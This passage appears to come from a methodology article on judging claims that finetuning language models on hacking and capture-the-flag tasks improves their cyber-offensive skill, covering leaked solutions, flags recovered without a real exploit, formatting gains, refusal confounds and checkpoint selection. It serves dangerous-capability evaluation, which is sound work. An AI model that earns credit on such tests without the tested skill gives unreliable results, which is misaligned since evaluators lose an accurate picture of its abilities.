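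New challenges are the best protection against leaked solutions. Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live competitions, where the agents solved 6.3% of the challenges, compared with 14.4% on NYU CTF Bench. Leaks may not explain the whole difference, because the live challenges may also have been harder. Public solutions don't always help models. *AICrypto* (2025) found that models did no better on 85 cryptography challenges with official solutions online than on 65 without them.

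A model can also find the correct flag without showing the skill the challenge is meant to test. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* examined 1,435 attempts by six models. For the median model, only 64% of the flags recovered on InterCode-CTF followed a demonstrated exploit. Memorization was a minor cause. Of the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's own reasoning, the model had worked out 115 and recalled nine. More often, the flag appeared in the target's output before the model had exploited anything. Nine more solved tasks on this benchmark therefore wouldn't necessarily mean nine more successful exploits.

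### Better answers or better formatting?

Training can teach a model to present its answers in the format the scoring program checks for. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) compared models before and after RL on mathematics, which taught them to put the final answer in a marked box. On one science question, the starting model wrote "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", while the trained model put a B in the box. Both were right, but a program that checked only the box marked the starting model wrong.

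That program measured a gain of 30.6 points across 500 such questions. Lyu then scored the same answers with a program that accepted a clearly stated answer in either place, and the gain shrank to 9.8 points. For four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on several multiple-choice tests, the average gain fell from 22.5 to 4.0 points, so 82% of the original gain came from formatting. When other language models read the answers instead of the second program, that share was 77%.

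Formatting explained almost none of the gain in a pair of 32-billion-parameter models trained by a different method, because the starting model already put its answers in the box when asked. Researchers can easily check how much of a gain comes from formatting, since they only have to score the saved answers again.

Hacking agents can also score poorly because they get the format of their commands wrong, which may explain why a small software-repair model scored zero on capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs). Testing a finetuned model in an unfamiliar harness would show how much of its gain depends on the familiar one.

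Refusals can distort the comparison even more. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 20 of the 40 it attempts. After training, it attempts all 100 and solves 50. Its score rises from 20% to 50%, but it still solves half of what it tries. Comparing the two versions only on the 40 tasks the starting model attempted would leave out the other 60. To cover those, an evaluator could train a second copy of the starting model only to stop refusing. The difference between the starting model and that copy would measure the effect of refusals, and the difference between that copy and the model trained on hacking would measure most of what the hacking practice added.

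### Tests that are too hard or too easy

A test can't show whether training helped if all scores are near 0%. Every version of gpt-oss failed the cyber ranges, for example, and the starting model in Mehta and colleagues' study solved none of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4. A model with a true success rate of 4% would still solve none of 66 tasks about 7% of the time, so a real change from 1% to 4% could easily go unnoticed.

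A model can score zero because of how the test is scored. Bradway and colleagues also tested their models on InterCode-Bash, a set of 60 command-line tasks, with a pass mark of 0.8 out of 1. Every model failed all 60. A third of each score came from comparing the model's final output with a reference answer, and this part was zero for every model on every task. No model could therefore score above about 0.67, which was too low to pass. With a pass mark of 0.5, the starting model passed 48 tasks, the RL-only version 52 and the version with SFT 42.

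Low scores also make ratios unreliable. In an early test of one held-out technique, the unix-ctf starting model succeeded in one of eight attempts, and the SFT version seemed to succeed about five times as often. Bradway and colleagues repeated the test with 30 attempts each. The starting model succeeded eight times and the SFT version 20 times, so the ratio fell to 2.5. They now recommend reporting the difference in points with its uncertainty.

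Easy tests can also hide effects. In *Reveree*, telling GPT-5.4 to write down its reasoning before each action raised its score on NYU CTF Bench from 33.9% to 45.8%. On the easier picoCTF challenges, it scored 81.5% with or without the instruction. An evaluator who used only picoCTF would have concluded that the instruction had no effect. A useful test leaves room for scores to rise or fall, so an evaluator may need tests at several levels of difficulty.

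### Choosing the best version on the test

Finetuning produces many versions of a model, one at each stage of training, and researchers have to decide which to report. If they pick the version with the highest test score, that score tends to overstate the model's ability, because it is partly due to luck.

Suppose a team saves ten versions of a model, each with a true success rate of 85%, and tests each one 100 times. Each score has a standard error of about 3.6 points, so the highest of the ten will average about 90%. If the team reports that score, it will report about five points of improvement that don't exist. The same thing happens when a team tries many prompts, rewards or training sets and reports the best result.

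Normann and colleagues avoided this by choosing their final version on reserved practice machines, then measuring it on a benchmark that played no part in the choice. Mehta and colleagues decided in advance to report the version from the end of training. Either method works, but an evaluator who looks for the strongest version to estimate the danger should measure that version again on fresh tasks.

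### A checklist for reading a transfer claim

- Did the researchers run the starting model themselves, in the same harness and with settings that suit it?
- Did they train a control model for just as long on something unrelated?
- How close are the test tasks to the training tasks, and could the model have seen the answers?
- How many tasks, test runs and training runs support the result, and could chance explain it?
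- Which tasks did the model gain and lose, and how many change when the same model repeats the test?
- Could better formatting or fewer refusals explain the gain?
- Did the scores have room to move in both directions?
- Did the researchers choose the final version before they saw its test score?
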